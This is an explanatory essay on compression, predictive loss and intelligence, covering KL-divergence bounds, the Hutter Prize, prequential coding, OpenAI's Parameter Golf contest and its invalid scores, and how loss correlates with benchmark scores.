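For any imperfect predictor, KL divergence limits the harm its wrong probabilities can do. Suppose an agent has to choose an action before it knows the outcome, and every combination of action and outcome has a penalty between 0 and 1. The true probabilities of the outcomes are p, but the agent relies on a model's probabilities q. It therefore takes action A, which has the lowest expected penalty according to q, even though action B is the best choice according to p.

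1. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected cost of any one action changes by at most d when we replace p with q.
2. The true expected cost of A is therefore at most d above its expected cost according to q. According to q, A costs no more than B. And the expected cost of B according to q is at most d above its true expected cost. Together, these facts mean that A costs at most 2d more than B.
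3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality states that d is at most √(D(p‖q) ÷ 2), with the KL divergence in nats.

So

extra expected cost ≤ 2d ≤ √(2 × D(p‖q))

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits the extra cost to 0.2. The same bound applies to the average extra cost over many situations if we use the average KL divergence, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

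The actual extra penalty can come very close to this limit. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60% and a model gives it a probability just under 50%, a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. An agent using this model leaves its umbrella at home. If a wrong choice has a penalty of 1 and a right one has none, the agent's expected penalty is 0.6, which is 0.2 higher than if it had taken the umbrella. A second model that gives rain a probability of 95% has a KL divergence of about 0.56 nats, more than 25 times as high, but an agent using it would take the umbrella. A lower KL divergence reduces the maximum extra penalty but doesn't improve every decision.

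For language models, the guarantee is very weak. Once the KL divergence reaches 0.5 nats, the limit on the extra decision loss is 1, the maximum possible value. The KL divergence of a passage is the sum over its tokens. If a decision depends on the whole of a 100-byte reply, a limit of 0.2 requires a KL divergence of about 0.0003 bits per byte. The difference between models A and B in the first section was more than 100 times as large. Nobody knows the entropy of text, so a real model's KL divergence on it can't be calculated.

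Even a very small average KL divergence gives a useful guarantee only for decisions about situations from the same source, in the same proportions. If one kind of question makes up a thousandth of the situations, the KL divergence on that kind could be as high as 20 nats when the average is 0.02 nats. Someone who asks only that kind of question would then have no useful guarantee.

The decision also has to depend on the variable that the model predicts. A model that predicts medical articles well will help someone bet on the text of the next article. Whether a treatment works is a different variable, and a good prediction of the text can be misleading about it if the articles are wrong.

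Finally, the agent's actions must not change the source. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, so that people who took it died more often even though it helped them. A perfect predictor of the hospital's records would give these patients a high probability of death. An agent that used this probability to decide whether to give the drug would withhold a useful treatment, because the probability reflects the doctors' practice of choosing the sickest patients, which no longer applies when the agent decides. Unlike a text predictor, AIXI has to predict how the environment will respond to its own actions.

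### People are worse than small models at predicting text

If predicting text as well as a person takes human intelligence, a model that does so should match people at other tasks too. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In their first experiment, 60 people read passages one token at a time and guessed each next token, making 18,530 guesses in total. They were right 29% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, also did better than every participant.

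Practice did not seem to help much. Seven players each made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy was still between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar way tokenizers divide words, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Counting correct first guesses doesn't measure loss, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Because nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, the researchers showed players two candidates, the true next token and one from GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters, and asked how likely each was to be correct. From 1,640 comparisons, they estimated the probabilities people would give to the true tokens. By this estimate, people predicted worse than GPT-2. This result is less reliable than the first, because some players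 found the scoring confusing and people are generally poor at giving accurate probabilities. Neither problem affects the first experiment, where players only had to name a token.

GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text but worse at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all of them. Predicting web pages also benefits from remembering a very wide range of facts, possibly more than a person could. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge, and it adds that a good next-token predictor could still be poor at planning.

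These results count against Hutter's claim that a program that compresses Wikipedia better than people would be AGI. The test used web pages rather than his Wikipedia file, but that difference seems unlikely to reverse the result. Mahoney had a narrower view. He thought a program that matched human prediction would have solved language modeling, and he treated building a useful system as a separate problem. But he had also presented text compression as equivalent to AI, and models reached human-level prediction while still far behind people at answering questions and writing code.

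None of these models was close to perfect, so they don't refute the argument about perfect predictors. Total loss combines gains of every kind, so a model can make up for weak reasoning with a better memory for names and common phrases. People and models have such different strengths that equal loss is weak evidence of equal ability. Loss could still be a good measure of ability when comparing models that learned in similar ways from similar text.

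### Solving puzzles by finding short descriptions

Hutter's first step is easier to test on small puzzles than on all of Wikipedia. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, each with its own hidden rule. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, before and after the rule applies, and has to produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a system called CompressARC that learns only from the puzzle it is solving.

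CompressARC approximates a search for the shortest program that prints the puzzle. The program feeds random numbers into a small neural network, which gives probabilities for each cell's color, and then samples the grids from these probabilities. Two strings of bits, called seeds, control the random choices. The seeds have to be longer when the network gives the known grids a lower probability. CompressARC adjusts the network and the distribution of its random inputs to make the seeds as short as possible. The program must print all the known grids correctly, but it can print anything for the missing grid. If simple explanations tend to be right, the shortest program should fill in the missing grid correctly.

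In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the color of a box depends on its position. After 50 rounds of adjustment, CompressARC copied the blue lines into its answer. After 200, it filled the areas between them with blobs of color, and by 350 it gave the boxes on each side the correct colors. The finished description contained the positions of the lines and a table matching four directions with four colors, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

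CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation set and 34.75% of the training set, with two guesses and about 20 minutes of computation per puzzle. A conventional neural network that also learned only from the example pairs in each puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. A brute-force search through possible rules, with no learning, had solved 40% of a different, private set.

The comparison with the conventional network does not isolate the effect of compression, because Liao and Gu designed their own network specifically for these puzzles. For example, it treats all colors alike, as well as all rotations and reflections of a grid, and it has built-in operations for shifting patterns by one cell. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, so the system contained some knowledge of the puzzles before it received the one it had to solve.

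The seeds are also only part of the program. A complete program would have to include the network's 76,000 parameters, which CompressARC fits separately to each puzzle but does not count in the length it minimizes. At one byte each, they would take about 600,000 bits. A grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten possible colors takes only about 3,000 bits under the simple encoding in *MADIL* (2025), which describes another puzzle solver based on short descriptions. So CompressARC shows that minimizing part of a description can reveal a rule from very few examples, given a network that suits the problem, but not that the shortest complete program gives the right answer.

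Other methods have scored much higher. Leading models now solve more than 96% of ARC-AGI-1, and scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, are also close to the maximum. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in results from December 4, 2026. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests a system without neural networks that searches for programs that best compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Its search also relies on pattern-matchers that its makers built in, so it doesn't test compression alone either.

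ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as tests of passive intelligence. The third requires an agent to explore and adapt to an unfamiliar interactive environment. This is closer to Hutter's definition of intelligence, because the agent's actions affect what it sees next. According to Faisal, the best model in the standard test setup scored 81.2% on the third version.

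### Does a short description prepare for novelty?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues that a short summary of past experience is not enough for generalization. He says generalizing means dealing with future uncertainty, which can conflict with compressing the behavior that worked best in the past, because details that have been useless so far may be needed later.

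Suppose someone is learning which mushrooms are poisonous, and all the poisonous ones they have seen were red. "Avoid red mushrooms" is a very short rule that fits everything so far. Keeping a full description of each mushroom to compare with new ones takes far more space, but only this method would give any warning about a brown mushroom with the same gills and smell as the poisonous ones.

Chollet turned this idea into a measure of how much novelty a task contains. Let T be the shortest program that performs optimally in training, and S the shortest program that performs well enough in the later test. Then

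generalization difficulty = H(S | T) ÷ H(S)

where H(S) is the length of S and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. The difficulty is zero if the training program already does well enough on the test. It is close to 1 if the training program is almost no help. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects that such lengths depend on the choice of machine, and it suggests reading the formula as inspiration instead of taking it literally.

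Chollet's objection is stronger against compressing behavior than against compressing data. A lossless compressor has to preserve every detail, including those like gills and smell that the rule about red mushrooms discards. Hutter makes this point on the Human Knowledge Compression Contest website, arguing that storing what looks like noise today does no harm and lets people reconsider it later. He also claims that the best possible compressor would find every regularity in the data and so match any specialized learning method, to the extent that the method works.

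That claim again concerns a perfect compressor, and even Solomonoff induction doesn't guarantee good predictions at every step. If the rules of the environment change after 1,000 observations, the change is part of the program that describes the environment, so the limit on total extra loss still holds. But the limit applies only to the total, so the predictor could be nearly perfect before the change and make most of its errors right after it, when the agent most needs good predictions.

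### Exact wording and the "blurry JPEG"

People usually remember the ideas in a text and forget the wording. Their memory resembles *lossy* compression, which saves space by discarding details, as the JPEG format does with images. This suggests that a lossless score might reward a model for capturing details that have little to do with intelligence.

Hutter replies that anyone can turn a lossy compressor into a lossless one by adding a list of corrections. He also doubts that we can always tell errors from information. Typing "y" for "z" is a common slip on some countries' keyboards, so a compressor that linked such errors to an article's subject would have found a real pattern. Mahoney argues that ignoring the wording would save little, because specifying one of 1,000 equally likely ways to express an idea in a sentence takes only about 10 bits. A lossy contest would also need human judges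 to decide whether the restored text kept the meaning.

Ten bits is noticeable, however. Mahoney estimates the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character, so a 100-character sentence takes about 100 bits.

In a 2023 New Yorker essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a form of lossy compression that keeps much of the information but not the exact words. Because the model paraphrases instead of quoting, he argued, it can seem to understand material that it has only stored approximately. Chiang agreed that understanding helps compression, since the best way to compress a large file of sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic. But GPT-3 often made mistakes when adding large numbers, which he took as a sign that it had not worked out those rules. Later models do much better at such sums, so this evidence is now weak.

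Comparing a model to an approximate copy of its training data also describes what the model retains better than how researchers score it. They score it on held-out text, where such a copy helps only with passages that resemble the training data. Arithmetic coding with the model is still lossless, even though the model's memory is inexact.

The objection about wording is harder to answer. Models differ in how well they predict spelling, style and formatting, and these differences affect their loss. A model can save as many bits by learning how a website writes its dates as by learning to follow an argument. Hutter says the extra information needed for the exact text is small and the same for every contestant. This is true of the entropy, which no predictor can avoid, but not of the KL divergence, which varies between models.

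## How is a model kept from scoring well by storing the text?

A program that contains a copy of a text can give every token in that text a probability of 1. Its loss on the text is then zero, but it has learned nothing that would help it predict other text. Language models can do this to a lesser degree. Developers train them on much of the public web, so a test passage may already be in the training data. This is called contamination, and it can make the loss lower than it would be on new text of the same kind.

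Researchers have three main ways to keep a model from scoring well by storing the text. They can add the model's size to the score, make the model learn the text while compressing it, or use text the model cannot have seen. Each method also changes what the score measures.

### Adding the size of the model

To restore a compressed file, the recipient needs the model as well as the file. If the sender has to supply both, the total description length is

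L(M) + log₂ [1 ÷ P(X | M)]

where X is the text, L(M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model M, and P(X | M) is the probability that the model gives to the text. The second term is the model's total loss in bits. Statisticians call this a two-part code.

In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter describes two extremes. A model that stores the whole text needs no additional data to reproduce it, but the model itself is at least as long as the compressed text would have been. A model that gives all strings of the same length equal probability takes up almost no space, but the additional data needed is as long as the original text. The best model is somewhere in between.

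Take the source from the first section that produces A three quarters of the time and B one quarter of the time. A model that gives the letters equal probability needs 1 bit per letter, and one with the correct probabilities needs 0.811. If writing down the correct probabilities takes 10 extra bits, the second model is better only for texts of more than 10 ÷ 0.189, or about 53, letters. The same calculation works for any two models:

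break-even length = extra model size in bits ÷ bits saved per letter (or per byte)

The score has to include the model's full size. If a contest counted only half of it, contestants could move the entire compressed text into the model and halve their score. Counting parameters instead of bits would be even easier to exploit, because one parameter with enough digits can encode all of Wikipedia. Hutter calculates that one standard statistical penalty would add only about 15 bits for that parameter.

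### The Hutter Prize

Hutter's contest applies the two-part code to enwik9, the first gigabyte of English Wikipedia. Contestants submit a compressor and a self-extracting archive, which is a program that prints the exact text. The score is the combined size of the two. Neither program may use the internet or outside files, so any dictionary or table of facts they use has to be inside them and adds to the score.

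The Hutter Prize rules also limit each program to 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of temporary disk space and roughly 50 hours on one core of the test computers. They forbid GPUs, the chips that developers use to train most neural networks. A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the old one, and the winner receives a share of €500,000 equal to the percentage reduction. Winners must publish their source code.

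The contest began in 2006 with a file of 100 million bytes. Mahoney's program paq8f, the starting point, reduced it to 18.3 million bytes, and by 2017 Alexander Rhatushnyak had brought this down to 15.3 million. Hutter made both the file and the prize fund ten times as large in 2020. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page lists these results for the larger file:

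| Date | Program | Total size in bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 (baseline) | phda9 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

The last entry, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, earned €7,950 and was still the record in April 2026. According to *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*, the archive takes up 110,351,665 bytes of the total and the compressor only 441,463.

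Programs in this family combine the predictions of many small statistical models and adjust the weight of each one as they read the text. Some of the latest gains came from preparing the file better. The *fx2-cmix* project page lists a new order for the articles, a dictionary method and a conversion step made for Wikipedia. The rules allow this, and they even allow a program that fails on every other file. Hutter argues that the major progress will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the text itself, and that these will compress other texts well too. But the contestants worked out the article order for this one file, and it improves the score without making the program better at predicting other text.

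### Why large models do badly

Chinchilla, the large model that Delétang and colleagues tested, compressed the same gigabyte to about 8% of its size, well below the prize record of 11%. However, its parameters take up 140 GB, so the compressed file and the parameters together are about 14,000% of the size of the original file. By this measure, gzip is far better than Chinchilla, and so is the researchers' small model with 3.2 million parameters, whose total is under 18%.

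No large model could avoid this result on a one-gigabyte file. Chinchilla would have to save 1,120 bits on every byte of text to offset the size of its parameters, and a byte has only 8 bits. Small networks can still be worth including. *cmix-obias*, a later prize entry that builds on fx2-cmix, contains a pretrained network whose parameters take up 23,002 bytes, so it needs to save only about 0.0002 bits per byte of text to offset them.

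A longer text would change the ranking. Chinchilla's compressed files are smaller than those of fx2-cmix by about 3% of the original text, so if both programs kept compressing at the same rates, the saving would exceed Chinchilla's own 140 GB after roughly 5,000 GB of text. This estimate probably favors Chinchilla, since developers usually include Wikipedia in the training data of such models and its weights may store some of the test file.

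*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, uses the same arithmetic to argue against the contest. A model that is one terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even only after 800 terabytes of text, because it must save 8 trillion bits to make up for its size, and 8 trillion ÷ 0.01 is 800 trillion. The essay praises the size rule for making memorization useless, but argues that the rule also excludes the very large models behind recent progress in AI, and that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream research in 20 years.

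This objection is strong against a contest with one gigabyte of text, but weaker against the two-part code itself. Hutter acknowledges that the rule excludes many of the best neural networks, and suggests using a larger body of text or training the network during compression.

The essay also argues that a milder size penalty would probably not help. A short program can need an impractically long time to find the patterns that a large model has already stored. Description length does not include this time, although it matters to anyone who uses the program. The Hutter Prize therefore measures how much a small program can learn from only one gigabyte of text in about two days on a limited processor.

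### Learning while compressing

A trained network is large, but the program that creates it can be short. It only has to specify the network's structure, the learning method and the starting values of the parameters, which can come from a fixed formula. *Prequential coding* (from "predictive" and "sequential") uses this to avoid storing the trained parameters:

1. Start with the untrained network.
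2. Use it to predict the next piece of text, and encode that piece with arithmetic coding.
3. Train the network on the piece.
4. Go back to step 2 until the text ends.

The decompressor starts with the same untrained network. It decodes the first piece, trains on it in exactly the same way, and then has the network it needs to decode the second piece. By the end it has recreated all the parameters, so nobody has to send them. If the pieces are x₁, x₂ and so on, the total description length is

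L(training program) + Σ log₂ [1 ÷ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

where each probability comes from a network trained only on the earlier pieces.

A very simple learner shows how little this can cost. Suppose a text has 1,000 letters, of which 750 are A and 250 are B. The learner starts without knowing how common each letter is. Each time, it gives A the probability

(number of A's so far + 1) ÷ (number of letters so far + 2)

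The first prediction is therefore 1/2. If the first letter is A, the next prediction for A is 2/3. The loss over the whole text is about 816 bits, whatever the order of the letters. A model with the correct probabilities from the start would have a loss of 811 bits, and one that always gave both letters equal probability would have a loss of 1,000, so learning the frequencies adds only about 5 bits.

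A network can't score well by storing the text, because it has to predict each piece before training on it. Memory improves the score only when a passage resembles an earlier one, which the decompressor already has by then.

The programmer Fabrice Bellard used this method in nncp, a compressor built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* mentions a version with 56 million parameters. At two bytes each, these parameters alone would take up 112 MB, more than the whole prize record.

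Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same Wikipedia file but without the prize's limits on time and hardware. Version 3.2 of nncp is in first place, with a compressed file of 106,632,363 bytes and a decompressor of 628,955 bytes. Compressing the file takes about 67 hours and restoring it takes almost as long, so nncp would be too slow for the prize. These are the approximate sizes, in megabytes, for the programs discussed so far:

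| Program | Compressed text | Program or parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 80 | 140,000 | 140,080 |
| Small model of Delétang and colleagues | 170 | 6 | 176 |
| fx2-cmix | 110.4 (includes the decompressor) | 0.4 (compressor) | 110.8 |
| nncp 3.2 | 106.6 | 0.6 | 107.3 |

Unlike Mahoney's ranking, the prize also counts the compressor's size. Without the compressor, fx2-cmix totals 110.4 MB, still about 3% more than nncp. So a neural network can beat the specialized programs even when its score includes everything the decompressor needs, provided it learns during compression.

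A prequential score rewards fast learning as well as good final predictions. Suppose two programs compress a one-gigabyte file. Both need 2 bits per byte at first and 0.8 bits per byte once they have learned the patterns of the text. The first program needs 50 million bytes to learn them and produces a 107.5 MB file. The second needs 200 million bytes and produces a 130 MB file. The two finished networks would still have the same loss on new text.

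This is useful for comparing ways of learning, but it doesn't measure how good a finished model is. Chinchilla would have to start again without anything it learned from its training data. A developer can still get a prequential score for that training data by having the model go through the data only once and recording the loss on each piece before the model trains on it. These losses add up to the size of the compressed data.

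Many networks are designed to go through their training data several times. Hutter points out that any such method can be converted to prequential coding by retraining the network from scratch after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on pieces of text. Each new network then predicts the text up to the next doubling. The training runs get longer, but together they use less text than the file contains, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is less than 16. But the network's predictions are often out of date, because just before each doubling it has learned from only half of the text so far.

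### Text the model has not seen

Researchers usually want to grade a finished model using much less than 5,000 GB of text. Held-out text makes this possible. A model can't have stored text it never saw, so the score no longer has to include the model's size. The score then reflects everything the model learned in training, including facts, and not only what it can learn from the test file.

It is hard to make sure that the test text is new to the model. Hutter distrusts this method and lists several ways it can fail. Many images and texts appear online more than once, so randomly splitting web data puts copies of the same item in both the training and test sets. Contestants who try many versions of a program against one test set will gradually adapt the program to that set. A dishonest contestant can hide the test text inside the program. Keeping the text secret prevents this, but nobody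 can be sure that it hasn't leaked.

One solution is to test the model on private text. In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded conversation about how it trained GPT-4.5. The staff members warned that if test text is too similar to the training data, any change that helps a model memorize will seem to make it more intelligent. They said the company's internal code was the best held-out text they had found, because they knew it was not on the internet, and joked about judging a model by its loss on this code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the company deliberately leaves such text out of its training data, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes a speaker who did not want it there even "to the slightest degree".

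Private code protects well against contamination, but outsiders cannot check the results or compare other companies' models on the same text. The code also comes from one company, so a low loss on it is most informative about a model's ability to write similar software.

The other solution is to test models on newly written text, which anyone can use. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes a contest in which programs train on a public copy of Wikipedia and then predict the changes that editors make over the following months. The organizers would remove vandalism from the edits and run every program themselves with the same computing budget. A good program would have to anticipate which facts will go out of date and which topics will grow. According to the essay, this tests knowledge of the world more than predicting an old encyclopedia does.

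The contest would also give every entrant the current champion's predictions and score only the improvement over them. If the champion gave the next token a probability of 1/4 and a new program gave it 1/2, the new program would gain 1 bit. A program that copied the champion would score zero. This would reward discoveries, but it would not measure a model's overall ability, because a very capable model whose predictions matched the champion's would also score zero.

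Testing on new text has its own problems. Some of the new text may still be in the training data, because people quote and republish old text. A model that finished training last month may also have a lower loss than one that finished a year ago only because its training data covers more recent events. Text from some months is harder to predict than text from others, so researchers would have to rerun the older models for every new test.

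### A contest to minimize bits per byte

In March 2026, OpenAI started Parameter Golf, a contest that combined a limit on size with held-out text. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, it attracted over 1,000 participants and more than 2,000 submissions. Each participant had to produce a language model that met two conditions:

- The model and its training code took up no more than 16 MB together.
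- Training took no more than ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of GPU made by Nvidia.

The score was the number of bits per byte on 50,000 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Participants could train on the other FineWeb documents. Making a model smaller than 16 MB did not improve its score, so participants had an incentive to use all the space.

OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte. According to *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, the final record was 1.0565, almost 14% lower. *Parameter Golf: What Really Works?* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the last record entry came in on May 1, a day after the deadline, and that OpenAI accepted it. The best result before the deadline was 1.058.

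*Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* includes samples from the starting model and from a better one that scored about 1.06. When continuing news articles, the starting model fell into long strings of repeated letters. The better model wrote mostly readable sentences, but neither model could multiply 15 by 13.

One of the first large gains came from scoring the same model differently. Participants replaced separate blocks of 1,024 tokens with a sliding window that moved 64 tokens at a time, which gave nearly every token at least 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte, about a fifth of the total improvement over the contest, and took 16 times as much computation.

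Other gains came from using the 16 MB better. Participants stored each parameter with 6 bits instead of 8, which freed about 4 MB for a larger network. They also ran some layers several times, which adds steps of computation without adding parameters. One late design performed 17 steps with 11 layers.

Changes to the tokenizer also helped. Increasing the vocabulary from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens raised the average token length from 2.4 to 3.7 bytes, so the model had fewer predictions to make. A later tokenizer called CaseOps replaced capital letters with lowercase ones and added special tokens to mark where the capitals had been. The model no longer needed separate tokens for "the", "The" and "THE", and the original text could still be fully recovered.

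The best models also kept learning during the test. They predicted each part of a document, recorded the loss, and only then trained on that part. This is prequential coding again, so the final scores partly reflect how quickly a model adapts to new text.

To find out which techniques mattered, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of submissions with and without each one. Most techniques looked helpful across all 1,430 submissions analyzed, but later entries used more of them and were also better in many other ways. Among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, most of these advantages nearly disappeared or became slight disadvantages.

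The main exception was combining the network with n-gram statistics, which are counts of what usually follows the last few tokens or bytes. Submissions that used one version of this method scored 0.080 bits per byte better than the others, even among the strong entries. *Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, however, describes several of the most impressive n-gram results as errors, and says one such method gave no improvement once participants calculated it correctly.

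The second account seems more reliable on this point. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded scores below 0.9 as suspicious, but many of the faulty n-gram entries had claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0, so some probably remained in the sample. OpenAI had verified only 61 submissions, and participants reported most of the other scores.

### Invalid scores

Some mistakes were hard to notice, but others led to claims that were obviously impossible. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), a list of proposed additions to a project, includes an entry from March 27 with a claimed score of 0.00000035 bits per byte. At that rate, a gigabyte of ordinary web text would fit into 44 bytes.

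One tokenizer lowercased all the text without recording where the capitals had been. This made the text easier to predict, but the score still divided the model's loss by the length of the original. The organizers rejected this method, and CaseOps later achieved much of the same effect without losing information.

In another case, a program used n-gram counts to raise the probability of likely tokens. Before deciding whether to do this, it checked whether the token it was about to predict started a new word, so it was using part of the answer. Participants later removed the faulty parts, and the final record model kept a corrected version of the method.

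A third group of entries combined the network's predictions for tokens with n-gram predictions for single bytes, so participants had to convert the network's token probabilities to byte probabilities. If a token had n bytes and probability p, they gave each of its bytes a probability of p^(1/n). Suppose there are four possible tokens, each with two bytes, a probability of 1/4 and a different first byte. This formula gives each first byte a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. The correct method is to add the probabilities of all tokens that start with a given byte, which gives 1/4 for each.

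During the contest, the community agreed on four rules for a valid score:

1. The prediction for a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
2. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1.
3. A model must record its loss on a passage before it trains on that passage.
4. The model may score each token only once.

These are the conditions under which a loss corresponds to a real compressed file. Arithmetic coding cannot work with probabilities that add up to 2, because the intervals would not fit between 0 and 1. A decompressor has no access to the next token until it has recovered that token. Requiring participants to compress and restore the test documents would have exposed the second and third mistakes immediately, but running a decompressor for every entry would have taken far more time than calculating the loss.

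AI coding agents made the errors spread faster. OpenAI reports that most participants used agents, and that some agents copied invalid methods from entries with unusually good scores and developed those methods further. The staff could not check every submission by hand when hundreds arrived in a day, so they built an automated reviewer to flag the ones that needed human attention.

The last dispute was about ordinary contamination. The test used documents 0 to 49,999 of the collection, so training data should have started at document 50,000. A script that many participants had copied started at document 10,000 instead, which put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents in the training data. The organizers disqualified the affected entries, though most of their creators had not known about the problem.

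The best of these entries scored 1.043 bits per byte, only 0.015 below the best valid entry at the time, and part of that difference may have come from real improvements. A 16 MB model that trains for ten minutes can store very little of the text. The same mistake could have a much larger effect for a model with billions of parameters and weeks of training.

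## How closely does loss track scores on benchmarks?

If a low loss on unseen text reflects general ability, models with a lower loss should score higher on benchmarks. Researchers who compared finished models from different developers found a strong overall trend, with some large exceptions. Others trained series of models and tried to forecast the large models' scores from the small models' results. These forecasts worked well for some benchmarks and badly for others.

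### A comparison of 31 models

The best-known comparison is the one by Huang and colleagues. They tested 31 base models from 2023 and early 2024, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nineteen were general-purpose models, nine specialized in code and three in mathematics. The researchers sorted 12 benchmarks into three areas and measured each model's bits per character on text that matched the area:

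| Area | Text | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mostly Python | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

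When scores and bits per character were both averaged over the three areas, their correlation was −0.93. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a falling straight line, with fewer bits always going with a higher score, and 0 would mean no linear trend. The typical error, which is the root mean square difference between the models' actual scores and those on the fitted line, was 3.1 points.

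The trend also held for single benchmarks. This surprised the researchers, because slightly rewording the questions can change a score by two points. Among the knowledge benchmarks, the correlation ranged from −0.88 for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can tell what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene, to −0.95 for TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Many models already scored above 80% on HellaSwag, which left little room for their scores to differ.

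Bits per character was a much steadier measurement than the benchmark scores. When Huang and colleagues drew three different samples of web pages, a model's bits per character typically varied by only about 0.002. They also found that the correlation with benchmark scores stopped improving once the sample had about 3 million characters.

The three Qwen models scored 9 to 15 points higher in mathematics than expected from their bits per character. To find out why, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each benchmark question that a model had found least likely. If a model gives even these tokens a high probability, it has probably seen the question before. The results suggested that Qwen's training data had included practice questions from GSM8K and MATH, and some of the test questions from MATH. The researchers therefore left the Qwen models out when they fitted the line for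 mathematics. With these models included, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.89 instead of −0.953.

The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored well above the line. The smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 32.0 on the coding benchmarks. A Llama model with 30 billion parameters needed almost the same number of bits per character for Python code but averaged only 21.1. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on private data resembling the benchmarks, but they could not check this. Without such a check, one can explain any score above the line this way, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

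Jamba, a model with 52 billion parameters, was also an exception, but in the other direction. It compressed the Python code better than DeepSeek's general model with 67 billion parameters, needing 0.244 bits per character rather than 0.280, yet it averaged only 35.1 on the coding benchmarks, compared with 43.0 for the DeepSeek model. Jamba came out several months after the code was written, so it may have seen some of it in training, but this is only a guess.

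### Newer code models

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the coding comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. They thought the problem was with the benchmark scores. All three coding benchmarks test only whether a model can write Python. Some developers had added example questions and answers to the pre-training data, which raised their models' scores. Other models gave answers in a format the grading program could not read. On one benchmark, 136 answers from StarCoder2-3B were empty after the program tried to extract the code.

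The researchers responded with new benchmarks covering several programming languages and four kinds of task: writing code, repairing it, explaining it and working out what it does. They also gave every model brief extra training on the same 4,995 examples, which they call format annealing. The models had probably already seen the sources of these examples, so the training was meant to teach the format of an answer without adding knowledge. Training stopped once no more than 1% of a model's answers were empty. For StarCoder2-3B, empty answers fell from 136 to 1.

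The researchers measured compression on 17 million characters of code in nine languages, taken from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. The correlation between bits per character and the *logarithm* of the average score was −0.956. It was the same on a second collection of private code, although the points were more scattered around the line.

Xuyang and colleagues changed the benchmarks, the training and the scale of the scores at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The fit was also worse for single tasks than for the average. Scores for repairing code varied a lot between models with similar compression, and the relationship was weaker for SQL, the database language, than for Python. On one benchmark with many programming languages, compression and scores were barely related, partly because the Qwen models added long, meaningless text to their answers.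 The researchers conclude that bits per character is promising but not yet precise enough to calculate a model's score.

### What follows from a correlation of −0.93?

A correlation depends on how different the models are from one another, as well as on how well the line fits. For a straight-line fit,

correlation² = 1 − (typical error ÷ standard deviation of the scores)²

where the standard deviation measures how far the models' scores spread around their average. In the main result of Huang and colleagues, a correlation of −0.93 and an error of 3.1 points imply a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. If the models had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same error would have given a correlation of only −0.63.

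The effect is visible in the researchers' own data. These are the correlations for knowledge and common sense, calculated from the scores they list for each model:

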